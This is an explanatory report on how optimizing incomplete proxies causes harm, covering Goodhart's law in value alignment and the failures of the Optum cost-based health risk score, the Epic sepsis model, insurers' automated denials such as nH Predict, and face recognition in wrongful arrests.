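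Optimizing an incomplete measure does more harm when very large errors in the measure are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, then among the top-scoring cases, higher scores go with lower true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example in which the error depends on the true value, and the average true value of the selected cases falls toward its minimum.

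Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants and a typist has mistakenly added two zeros to the incomes of 100 of them. If the lender offers its best terms to the 10,000 applicants with the highest recorded incomes, at most 1% of the offers go to people whose incomes were mistyped. If it makes only 100 offers, nearly all of them may go to those people, even though the data and the ranking are the same. But the harm has a limit, since the lender can do no worse than pick the least suitable applicants.

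The unlimited decline in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore doesn't carry over to a ranking system alone, though it is more relevant to the institution that uses one. A hospital that uses medical cost as a proxy for need, or a lender that pays bonuses for low rates of late payment, can shift money and staff year after year toward whatever the measure counts. This shift is slow, and people can stop it if they notice the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that not every proxy becomes harmful, but recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. Testing on held-out records of old loans doesn't do this.

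### Optimizing harder and spreading wider

Neth gives two reasons why proxy failure matters especially for AI: developers often train systems with a lot of optimization pressure, and they may deploy them on a very large scale. In the staffing example, the strength of optimization determines whether an office ends up at (8, 2) or (9.9, 0.1). Breadth determines how many offices end up there, so it multiplies whatever gain or loss each office has. If 1,000 offices use the system and all stop at (8, 2), they gain about 1,390 units of utility in total. If they all continue to (9.9, 0.1), they lose about 1,400.

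Broader automation can also make selection stricter. A lender that picks the best 100 applicants out of 1,000 takes one in ten, but if the pool grows to a million, it takes one in 10,000. Extreme errors then matter far more. Selection doesn't become stricter if the lender always accepts the same share.

Broader automation can also increase the number of things the proxy omits. When landlords and employers adopt a score built to predict repayment, people's homes and jobs come to depend on it, but the score still measures only repayment. In the model, L has grown while J has stayed the same. With the lender's utility function, cutting one omitted attribute from 2 to 0.1 lowers utility by 3.0 units and cutting five lowers it by 15, while raising x1 from 2 to 10 adds only 1.6. The theorem requires only one omitted attribute with a low enough floor, and each new use may introduce one, though an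 attribute that doesn't compete with the proxy for resources adds no such risk. Giving the system more authority can also lower the floors. For example, full automation removes the employee who kept x2 from falling to zero by refusing to leave complaints unanswered.

### Changing the measure before it fails

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to forbid the system to change any attribute the proxy omits. With x2 fixed at 2, the lender's system stops at (8, 2) and does no harm. In practice, designers would have to protect a long list of attributes, including many they haven't identified.

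Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each review, people work out how much utility a small increase in each attribute would add per unit of resources, and put the attributes with the highest values into the proxy. At (8, 2) these values are 1/8 for processing and 1/2 for complaints, so the managers would tell the system to maximize x2. It would then move people back toward (5, 5), where the two values are equal and the managers should stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating improves matters if returns diminish, the system wastes nothing, and people review it often relative to how fast it changes the world. Without the assumption about waste, the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

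Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute and its effect on utility wouldn't need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed and changes in utility may have other causes, such as a recession. A lender that never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid lacks part of the evidence it needs. Using several proxies at once helps, but all of them may omit the same thing.

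Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the system operates, or limiting its capabilities, for example by ending training early or keeping the system close to an earlier version. They prove that even with very little information about what people want, some proxy optimized weakly enough does better than acting without information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable level of optimization exists but doesn't show how to find it.

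Cross and colleagues favor designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions as ranked by the proxy, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous but scores highest on the proxy. A system that maximizes the proxy will choose it every time, while the quantilizer will choose it about once in 10,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, the quantilizer would still cause about 100 disasters. Choosing from the top 10% would cut that to about 10, but its other decisions would be worse.

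## What has gone wrong when medical decisions were automated?

Medical software can do harm because it predicts the wrong quantity, because a hospital uses it on patients unlike those it was trained on, or because the organization using it saves money by refusing care. A developer can fix the first problem once for all its customers, but each hospital has to check whether the software suits its own patients, and neither step removes the financial incentive to refuse care.

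### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give extra help to patients with complex health needs, and use software to find those patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such learned system, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The paper didn't name the developer, but the AI Incident Database, which keeps a copy of Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), lists the developer as Optum.

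*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of lecture slides that reprints much of the paper, explains how the program chose patients. The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. The program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider whether the program would help.

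Obermeyer and colleagues compared about 100,000 of these yearly scores with records of how ill the patients were. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with equal scores should have been about equally sick. Among patients the system rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. They also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. Based on other medical studies, the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

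The software did, however, predict costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work to go. The second person will probably cost less next year, so software that predicts costs correctly will give the extra help to the first.

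Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

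To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers ran a simulation with a fixed number of places. They compared a White patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if he or she was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working system would probably achieve a smaller increase, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have. The simulation also measured health by counting conditions, so a mild condition counted as much as a severe one.

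There was some reason to predict cost, since sick people cost more on average and the program was partly meant to save money. But such programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, instead of total costs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan may be right that the buyers wanted to cut spending, but total cost was a doubtful target even for that purpose.

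### The same software with a new target

To test other targets, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Performance dropped most when the chronic-illness model was used to predict total cost. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the top 3% from the total-cost model.

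The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict an index that combined health and cost instead of future cost alone. Autor reports that this cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives a similar account. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build the improvement into a later version. The result comes from stored data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals later enrolled different patients.

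The same flaw appeared in the national data, so it can't have been a quirk of one hospital's patients. Changing vendors might not have helped either. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Health systems with different vendors could therefore have made correlated errors because their vendors had chosen to predict the same thing.

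Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find the flaw because they could see the commercial system's predictions, inputs and target, together with its patients' later health. Outside researchers can rarely see all of these.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Medical software with a bad target can do the same damage everywhere, but other medical software works well in one hospital and poorly in the next. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic records for about 41% of the US inpatient market, released the first version of the model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold set by the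 hospital.

Researchers usually summarize such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show how many patients a hospital will flag or how many of the flags will be right.

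Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest in the two where sepsis was most common. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold used there, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

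Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, so they are likely, but not certain, to perform worse elsewhere. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own sites. The AUROC of the End-of-Life Care Index fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

The timing of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. During 2023, staff received alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits or hospital stays. Only 550 of these patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The model gave no alert for another 3,180 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the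 share of cases it caught, was 14.7%.

If an alert counts as a success whenever the patient has sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, the positive predictive value rises to 31.4% and the sensitivity to about 41%. But in half of these successes, the alert came after sepsis had begun. One input to version 1 was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. A model can score well by using signs that a doctor has noticed the problem, without giving the doctor any useful warning.

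A hospital's patients can also change while the software stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts from version 1 of the software as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained.

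Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had canceled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study didn't measure accuracy. Still, alerts rose across the group of hospitals when many of them had little staff time to spare, though some of the smaller hospitals had no increase.

### One score in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and Epic lets each customer adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used version 1.

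*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had first adjusted the model. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one, then measured how many false alarms it produced at that threshold.

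| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis (base rate) | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. At Michigan, 1,345 encounters involved sepsis and 31,297 did not. The model correctly flags 60% of the first group, or about 810 encounters. With a specificity of 0.83, it wrongly flags 17% of the second group, or about 5,300 encounters. So about 13% of the roughly 6,100 flags are right. Over the four months of the study, the model misses about 540 sepsis cases and produces about 7 true flags and 44 false ones a day.

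Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not in the other three systems. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if MetroHealth used Michigan's 14, it would get more false alarms. The score ranks patients by risk, but a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The four systems had also adjusted the model to their own records, so each calculated the score with a slightly different formula. Differences in thresholds therefore reflect more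 than differences between patients.

The hospitals' patients do differ, though. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, which treat complicated cases. Sepsis there more often begins after admission, and is then harder to predict than an infection a patient brings from home. Patients there also stay longer. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, and each extra score is another chance for a patient without sepsis to cross the threshold.

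The base rate separately affects positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity of the four, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because so few of its patients had sepsis. If Oregon, with its base rate of 6.4%, had matched MetroHealth's specificity of 0.96, about half of its flags would have been right. Only a quarter were, because its patients were harder to classify. A hospital can't predict its own results from just one of these factors, so Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model locally.

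Version 2 performed better than version 1 on the same patients in all four systems. Its warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, early enough to be useful. But the researchers didn't measure whether patients lived longer. Trials have found that some medical AI helps patients, while other research suggests that clinicians can lose skill by relying on it. This kind of validation can't show whether the sepsis model has either effect.

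The definition of sepsis was also incomplete, because the study counted a patient as having it only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If everyone missed a real case, the records would show no sepsis, and a correct alarm would count as a false positive. The most serious mistakes may therefore leave no trace in the data, as with borrowers whom a lender wrongly rejects.

### Counting patients or counting alarms

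The figures in the table count each patient once, but staff may get several alarms for the same person. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The hospitals ran version 2 without adjusting it and without showing the scores to staff, so alarms couldn't have influenced treatment.

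When results were counted by patient, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised 6 false alarms for each true one. When its predictions were evaluated throughout the stay, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one. Part of the difference arose because patients without sepsis typically went home within hours, which left the model little time to raise a false alarm about them and made the results by patient look better.

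Many hospitals silence repeat alarms for a few hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alarms, though most of the remaining alarms were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm could silence a later correct one for the same patient. The simulation covered one health system and used an unadjusted model, so it doesn't prove that silencing always fails, but it gives hospitals a reason to test the silencing rule along with the model.

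Nobody in these studies gains from a false alarm. The hospital pays for the wasted staff time, and nurses complain when there are too many alarms, which led Michigan to switch off version 1. In insurance, however, a wrong refusal can save the insurer money while someone else bears the loss.

### Who decides what insurance will pay for

A doctor can recommend a treatment, but in the United States an insurer often decides whether to pay for it. Under prior authorization, the insurer must approve the treatment before the patient gets it. The insurer can also approve care for a limited time and then stop paying. This matters a great deal for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital, because the patient has to go home or pay the bill when the insurer stops paying.

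The best-known lawsuit over software in medical decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgments.

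According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will need care and gives a target discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. They also allege that patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before payment denials began, and that staff refused to show patients the tool's reports, saying they were proprietary.

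If the 1% allegation is true, even an excellent prediction could lead to wrongful denials. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 19 and 21 days. A perfect prediction of their average would be 14 days for each patient. If payment stops on day 14, four patients lose a total of 16 days of care they need. One percent of 14 days is about three hours, so the rule would leave staff no room to help those four. A target for each employee's average caseload would be less rigid, since short stays could offset long ones.

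The model may also predict how much care patients received instead of how much they needed, because the length of the past stays it was fitted to depends partly on when earlier insurers stopped paying. The complaint doesn't establish that this happened. Its main accusation concerns how the prediction was used and the money it saved, which a more accurate model wouldn't resolve.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that the company doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, later told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that the tool helps patients, families and clinicians plan recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The central dispute is therefore how much authority the tool has in practice.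 A physician's name on a denial doesn't settle this if the physician had to follow the tool's prediction, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The complaint's opening paragraph claims that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90% error rate. News reports and social media posts have widely repeated this number, which doesn't come from a test of the model. Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs state "upon information and belief" that patients win more than 90% of appeals against claim denials, and they treat this as evidence that the model is inaccurate.

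Appeals can't provide an error rate when few people appeal, and the complaint puts the share at roughly 0.2%. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate for denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% success rate on appeal higher than the error rate for all denials. An error rate for the model would also have to include the cases in which it led to approval.

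The 0.2% figure is also doubtful here. The complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90% claim as well, and says the claim seems to rest on data about the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than UnitedHealth's own plans.

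The number of successful appeals still matters. If patients nearly always win, a careful insurer would want to know why it refused them. A low appeal rate also helps a bad practice survive, because the insurer pays for refused care only when somebody appeals. In the example, an insurer that wrongly refused 50,000 people would have to reverse only 180 decisions.

According to Becker's, a 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, or whether the tool caused them, since other policies may have changed at about the same time. The magistrate judge mentioned the finding in March 2026 when ordering the company to hand over documents dating back to 2017, because a comparison requires records from before the company used the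 tool.

That order covers documents analyzing nH Predict, as well as performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether the company rewarded staff for following the tool's predictions. The judge refused to order release of the source code. This may matter less to the central allegation than it seems, because the code could show how the tool estimates a length of stay but not what happens to an employee who disagrees with the estimate.

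The court has dismissed most of the claims but let parts of those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. It has not ruled on whether the remaining allegations are true. In August 2026, expert reports and the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients were still to come, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). As of October, the latest filing on Georgetown Law's list was a scheduling order of September 18. Later that month, Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a "breaking" story about the 90% figure was nearly three years old.

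The plaintiffs argue that plans were worth less than members paid for them because nH Predict replaced proper review, and they count the difference as one measure of damages. By that measure, members who never needed a nursing facility were also harmed. If a court accepted it, damages would grow with the number of people UnitedHealth insured as well as the number it refused coverage.

### Cigna's bulk denials

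Systems that don't learn from data can raise the same questions. In 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a program at the insurer Cigna that compares the code for a procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on a list of acceptable combinations, the program marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor can sign off on many such claims at once. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

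Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no AI and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also points out that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, although a patient may still get a bill.

Cigna describes PxDx as a rule-based system, so it is useful here only for comparison. As in the allegations about nH Predict, the insurer saves money on each denial, and human approval may mean little.

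### Paying contractors out of the savings

In January 2026 Medicare itself began to test automated review in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorization for few services, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and human reviewers to check requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers open to overuse, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations.

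Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $1,000 for stopping a $10,000 operation, even if the operation was necessary, unless someone caught the mistake. Medicare can adjust payments for quality, so the strength of the incentive to deny necessary care depends on how reliably the agency detects wrongful denials.

The agency tells critics that licensed clinicians, not software, make every decision to deny. This prevents a program from refusing treatment with no person involved, but the incentive to deny remains because the clinicians work for or with a company that earns more when Medicare spends less. Clinician review also doesn't protect patients whose requests are eventually approved but who get worse while they wait.

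A better target or local testing could make the reviews more accurate, but neither would change what the company earns from a wrongful denial that nobody challenges. Medicare could weaken that incentive by paying a fixed fee per review, or by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials. The sample would also provide an error rate, which appeals can't do because they leave out patients who never challenged their denials.

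## How do errors arise in face recognition and criminal risk scores?

Police use face recognition to identify people, and courts use risk scores to predict what a known person will do. Both are learned systems, and their errors depend on the people they are applied to as well as on the software. A face search becomes more likely to pick out an innocent person as the database grows, and a risk score that works well in one court can be mostly wrong in another.

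### Searching millions of faces

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with every photo in a database of mugshots or driver's licenses. The probe image is often a still from a security camera. This is a one-to-many search, unlike the one-to-one comparison a phone makes when it unlocks for its owner. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida, describes how the police search works. The software turns each face into a numerical template, calculates how similar the probe's template is to each stored one, and lists the people with the highest scores.

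Suppose the software declares a match whenever the score passes a threshold, and a comparison between two different people passes it with probability f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N strangers matches is (1 − f)^N, so

Chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| Photos in the database | f = one in a million | f = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
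| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 38,500,000 | almost 100% | 3.8% |

The last row is the size of FACES, a database run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida. It held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search with an f of one in a million would produce about 38 false matches on average.

Good software does much better than one in a million. In one of its continuing series of tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searches 1.6 million police photographs. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in the database produce a false match. By 2025, the best products missed well under 1% of the people who were in the database at that threshold. If the comparisons were independent, f would be about 1.9 in a billion, and the same threshold would give a false match in about 7% of searches of a database as large as FACES. A police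 department could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more culprits. These results also come from clear, front-facing photographs, which security cameras rarely take.

The comparisons aren't independent, because a blurred face resembles many people at once. Suppose 90% of searches use good images with an f of 0.1 in a million, and 10% use bad ones with an f of 9.1 in a million, so the average is still one in a million. In a database of a million photos, only about 19% of searches would produce a false match, instead of 63%, but each bad image would produce about nine false matches on average.

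False match rates also differ between groups of people, often by a factor of 10 to 100 depending on the algorithm, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found in a 2019 NIST report on demographic effects. If the rate is one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another, a search of 100,000 people from the first group has a 10% chance of a false match, compared with 63% for the second.

A larger database is more likely to include the culprit. But police can also run searches with no threshold, and then the software always returns the most similar faces it has. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Suppose police run 1,000 searches that each return ten people, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them. Even if the software finds all 600, 94% of the 10,000 people it lists are the wrong person.

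A similarity score measures how alike the templates of two photos are, so a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the photos show the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them. The ACLU points out that a bigger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, even when the culprit isn't in it.

### From a list of candidates to an arrest

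A false face recognition match does harm only when somebody acts on it. Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps alleges that the search began with a fake ID that a woman had used at several banks. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran face recognition software, which picked out a photo of Lipps from social media as a possible lead. A Fargo detective, whom she doesn't accuse of using the software personally, then requested a warrant.

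Lipps says she differed from the woman in the banks' security footage in build, facial features and tattoos. The choice of probe image may matter, because the photo on a fake ID doesn't have to show the person carrying it. Even a correct match to the card could have led police to the wrong woman. Comparing Lipps with the footage would have tested whether she was the woman at the banks, which a better algorithm couldn't do from the card's photo.

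Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. Tennessee authorities held her for several months while they dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match may not account for all of her time in jail. A North Dakota court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. After bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, prosecutors dropped the charges, and she was released on Christmas Eve. She says that by then she had lost her home and her car.

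Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). In March, Fargo's police chief at the time had acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that the police should not have used the face recognition tool (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*). But the city's lawyers deny all of her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case.

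Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, is the plaintiff in the ACLU's lawsuit. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), Dillon alleges that the police searched with poor-quality security images and that facial recognition software rated him "a 93% match". Police arrested him in 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

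The ACLU alleges that the investigating officer knew of several facts that pointed away from Dillon and left them out of the warrant application. The suspect was said to be a regular at the restaurant, and a search of license plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles weren't in the county around that date. A witness had picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, which looked like a second piece of evidence, but the ACLU alleges that this witness hadn't seen the crime.

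After a face search, even an honest and attentive witness's identification adds less evidence than it seems to. Police normally fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble the suspect. If the software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, the suspect will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup does, guilty or not. The errors of the search and the witness are therefore correlated, because both depend on the same resemblance.

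Suppose one lead in five is right, and a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 10% of the time if not. An identification then raises the chance that the police have the right person from 20% to 60%. If innocent suspects are lookalikes whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, an identification raises that chance only to 27%.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which Dillon also originally sued, told ABC News that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find grounds for arrest solely because someone's photo appeared in the results. It added that only such an officer could be liable. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said they couldn't comment. The ACLU's amended complaint, filed in July 2026, no longer names the Pinellas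 sheriff as a defendant.

In both cases, according to the plaintiffs, one agency ran or supplied the search and another sought the warrant. Sharing software lets a small department use a search system it could not build itself, but the officer who asks for the arrest may know little about how weak the lead is. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022. Because a shared database is so large, people can also become suspects in cities they have never been to. A search of local mugshots would not have included either Lipps or Dillon.

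### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith of Kentucky held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling came in a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio against a detective in the Florence Police Department, whom he accuses of relying solely on face recognition. Osorio had been jailed on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time.

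The detective denies wrongdoing. Qualified immunity protects officials from many lawsuits unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law, and he argued that Osorio hadn't shown one. Meredith refused him immunity at this stage, writing that there was "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The court let the case continue but hasn't found that Osorio's account is true. Other federal courts don't have to follow the decision, and it leaves open how much corroboration is enough. A detective could say that a witness confirmed the match by picking the suspect from a lineup, although the witness may only be repeating the software's mistake. To prevent this, Detroit and Indiana have banned arrests that rest only on a face search and a lineup.

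The principle wasn't new to the police. Osorio alleges that Florence's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause", the legal standard for an arrest. Jacksonville Beach had a similar order, though the ACLU complains that it didn't tell officers what else they had to check. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a match to an anonymous tip, which police may follow up but which can't justify a warrant alone. The Kentucky ruling could have more effect than these policies did, because it exposes an individual detective to a claim for damages.

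### Why the known cases don't give an error rate

As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The complaint doesn't name Osorio among its examples. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described the arrest of another innocent man, aged 38, by Jacksonville officers. If the ACLU's count includes neither Osorio nor this man, at least 17 cases are now known.

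The rate of wrongful arrests should be calculated from the number of arrests that followed a face search, but nobody has published that number nationally. The number of searches is the wrong denominator because most searches don't lead to an arrest, and officers discard many wrong leads. Using it would make fifteen wrongful arrests across the whole country over several years look like a tiny fraction. The original version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) puts the number of FACES searches alone at more than 8,000 a month, or about 96,000 a year.

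The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, was arrested in June 2021 at the request of police in Maryland, but her case wasn't reported until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. More arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably be reported later. Others never will be, because a defendant may plead guilty to a lesser charge or never learn that the police used face recognition.

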